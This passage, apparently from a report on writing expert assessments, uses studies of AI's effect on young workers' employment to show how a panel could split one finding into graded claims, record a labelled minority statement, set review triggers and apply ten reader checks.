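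| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers whose employers did or didn't encourage chatbots | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, surveyed in 2023 and 2024 | Effects on earnings and hours close to zero |
| Banque de France | More and less exposed occupations | France, since late 2022 | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations; no discernible fall in total headcount |
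| Mehdi and Frenette | More and less exposed occupations | Canada, November 2022 to December 2025 | Employment generally grew whatever the exposure |
| Statistics Canada, November 2026 | More and less exposed jobs | Canada | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. According to Brookings, several prominent studies combine measures of exposure or use with employment data to see whether the two are correlated. Bengio and colleagues warn that most studies rely on such indirect measures because there is little data on how much each occupation actually uses AI.

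The 19% is easy to misread as a 19% loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The ratio is

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which is 19% below 1. Some of the gap could reflect people who found other work. A graduate who takes a job in construction because no software firm will hire her widens the gap from both sides, although she is employed. Total employment of the age group fell by only about 2%.

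### Why the results can differ without anyone being wrong

A large gap among young workers can disappear in the total. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have been higher by at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2%.

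The whole sample grew by about 6% over the same period, so someone looking only at the total would see nothing unusual. For the same reason, the Banque de France can find less hiring of young people without a fall in headcount.

The Danish and American studies compare different things. If every firm in an occupation stopped hiring beginners because managers expected AI to do the work soon, workers at firms that encourage chatbots and at firms that don't would be affected alike, and Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison would show no effect. The American comparison would show the change, but it would also reflect anything else that happened to exposed occupations, such as a fall in demand for graduates. Much of the Danish evidence also follows people who already had jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the American gap comes from reduced hiring. The Danish surveys ended in 2024,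 whereas the American gap kept widening until mid-2026.

Even within one country, the result depends heavily on the data used. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in ADP's payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

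In Canada, the slowdown may be part of a broader hiring slowdown. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that employment grew more slowly among people aged 15 to 29 than among those aged 30 to 49. When employers everywhere hire less, people looking for their first job suffer most, with or without AI.

### Three claims instead of one

If a panel privately asked its members whether AI is reducing young people's employment, some would probably answer about the total number of jobs, some about hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and some about whether AI is the cause, so the panel should ask about each separately. The ratings below are the author's illustration and use the terms in *ICD 203*. A real panel would collect its own ratings from its members. The illustration covers only the United States, where the evidence is most detailed.

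The first claim is that AI had very likely (80–95%) not reduced total American employment by more than 2% by June 2026. None of the studies shows a fall in total employment, and even if the youth gap consisted entirely of lost jobs, it would amount to little more than 1% of the payroll sample. Confidence is moderate because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

The second claim, also very likely (80–95%), is that since late 2022 employers have cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds more in exposed occupations than in others. The pattern holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or use any of five other measures of exposure. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. Confidence is moderate in the direction of the effect but low in its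 size, because the payroll records and the government survey differ so much.

The third claim, that AI is the cause, needs a threshold, because "AI contributed to the gap" would be true even if AI had put only ten people out of work. A more useful claim is that AI accounts for at least a quarter of the gap in the payroll records, which is likely (55–80%).

The best evidence for it is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use it to complement their own work. But the data on use come from Anthropic, which sells the model in question, so a panel should label them as company evidence.

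Confidence in the third claim is low, mainly because the estimate depends on whether it is adjusted for education. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to 9 points. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from books, this adjustment removes some of AI's effect. But if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills, the unadjusted estimate includes a decline that AI didn't cause.

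Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the others in 2020. They have since lost about 30 points, but roughly 13 of those only reversed the earlier gain.

### A minority statement about remote work

Fortune (2026) reports that critics pushed back immediately when the first version of the Stanford study came out in August 2025. One rival explanation is remote work. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home weakens firms' incentives to hire young people.

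The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. The statement below is an invented example based on their result. The majority's reply is also invented, but its figures come from the Stanford study.

> **Minority statement 1**
>
> **Contested sentence:** "It is likely (55–80%) that AI accounts for at least a quarter of the gap in the payroll records."
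>
> **Alternative finding:** Remote work could explain much of the gap, and AI's share is unknown.
>
> **Reasons:** People can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, and firms have less reason to hire beginners they can't train in person. In data from online professional profiles and job advertisements, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI.
>
> **What would settle it:** Both teams should analyse both data sets, using the same definition of a junior worker.
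>
> **Names and numbers:** This statement names Lambert and Schindler. The panel would add their interests and the number of members on each side.
>
> **Majority's reply:** In the payroll records, accounting for remote work reduces the difference only from 18 points to 15. More exposed occupations also grew more slowly among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk. We agree that the definitions differ, since the payroll study uses age and the other uses a seniority code.

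The test in the statement would take few resources because both data sets already exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have done part of it by following the other team's method as closely as their own data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Nobody has yet run the Brynjolfsson team's method on the online profiles.

### Dates and triggers

A panel publishing in early February 2027 could set its evidence cut-off at 30 November 2026. This leaves two months for review and is late enough to include the second Canadian study.

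The expiry date should be 30 June 2027, a year after the newest payroll data. On the Stanford team's current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 23% by the expiry date, and a minister still quoting 19% would be understating it by nearly a fifth.

Two events should bring the check forward:

- The gap moves at least four points from the printed figure, or the Stanford team changes how it calculates the gap. The team has promised monthly updates on a public dashboard, so anyone can check. If the recent pace continues, a four-point change would come in about May 2027, shortly before the expiry date. An earlier one would mean that the trend had sped up or reversed.
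- Researchers publish a study comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, covering at least 25,000 workers and reporting hiring of people under 26 separately. The third claim is the weakest, and this is the kind of study that could change it. The size matches the Danish surveys, so a small pilot would not set off a review.

Even a large study of this kind might not be conclusive. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have had different hiring plans.

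### Replaying 2026

If the February 2026 Safety Report had included these triggers and the 16% figure from November 2025, six publications would have come to the secretariat's attention.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What the secretariat does |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Mehdi and Frenette | Records it as too late for the report. It agrees with the finding on total employment. |
| 1 July | UN panel's report | Nothing, because it summarises existing studies. |
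| 22 July | Dobson's article on remote work | Invites the researchers to write a minority statement. |
| 12 August | Stanford revision | Starts a review, because the method has changed and the gap has grown by four points. |
| October | Banque de France | Adds it at the next check, as support from a second country for the claim about hiring. |
| November | Second Statistics Canada study | Adds it at the next check, as a reason for caution about blaming AI. |

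The 16% and 19% figures come from different calculations, so replacing one with the other after the August revision would have been a mistake. It would have implied an increase of three points, when the increase on the newer measure was four.

The review would also have found reasons to trust the size of the gap less. In their August summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's hiring, the method behind the 16%, had become more sensitive to the researchers' choices. The panel would therefore have printed a larger gap with less confidence. It would also have changed the sentence about "declining demand" to one about hiring, because young workers in exposed occupations were not losing their jobs at a higher rate than others.

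Neither trigger covers the second Canadian study, so it would not have been considered until a scheduled check. A third trigger for studies by national statistics offices would cover it but lead to more reviews.

### The old and new versions

The finished text would look like this:

> **AI and young workers in the United States.** (1) AI had very likely (80–95%) not reduced total employment by more than 2% by June 2026. Our confidence is moderate, because employment kept growing but nobody can observe what it would have been without AI. (2) Since late 2022, employers have very likely (80–95%) cut hiring of people aged 22 to 25 more in AI-exposed occupations than in others. Our confidence is moderate for the direction, because several studies agree, but low for the size. In payroll records, employment of this age group in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less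 exposed occupations. In a national survey, the gap up to 2024 was much smaller. (3) AI likely (55–80%) accounts for at least a quarter of the gap in the payroll records. Our confidence is low, because differences in education or remote work could explain much of it (minority statement 1). This finding uses evidence up to 30 November 2026 and should be treated as unchecked after 30 June 2027.

It has about 170 words, compared with 24 in the Safety Report's sentence and 42 in the UN panel's. If a panel did this for thirty findings, they would take up about 5,000 words, or ten pages. That is reasonable for a report of more than a hundred pages, but too much for an executive summary, where a shorter version would have to do:

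> Total employment in the United States has kept growing. Employers have very likely (80–95%) cut hiring of people in their early twenties more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere. AI likely (55–80%) accounts for at least a quarter of the difference, but the evidence for this is weak and disputed (statement 1, data to June 2026).

A labour minister who read only the Safety Report's sentence might reasonably set up a retraining scheme for writers, or wait for clearer signs. The new version suggests instead that young people are struggling to get their first job in certain occupations. A scheme that helps them find one could make sense whatever the cause, so the minister can act on the second claim without settling the third. A tax on companies that replace staff with AI would depend on the third claim, which the minister can see has weak evidence.

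The longer version has a drawback, which is that some readers will remember only the 19%.

### Ten checks for any AI assessment

Readers can apply these checks to any finding they plan to rely on. A finding that fails a check may still be correct, but the failure is a reason to write to the authors before spending money based on it.

1. Is the finding precise enough that you can describe a result that would prove it false?
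2. Do the authors separate what happened from what caused it?
3. Can you tell how many of the authors agree, how many disagree and how many have no view?
4. If anyone disagrees, can you read their reasons and the majority's reply?
5. Do the authors give a range of numbers beside words such as "likely", or say plainly that they have no estimate?
6. Do they rate the quality of the evidence separately and give a reason for the rating?
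7. Can you find out when researchers collected the newest data behind the finding?
8. Is there a date or a named event that will make the authors check the finding again?
9. Does the wording in the summary match the chapter, including the people, places and systems that the researchers studied?
10. Can you tell who paid for the main evidence, and whether they sell the product in question?
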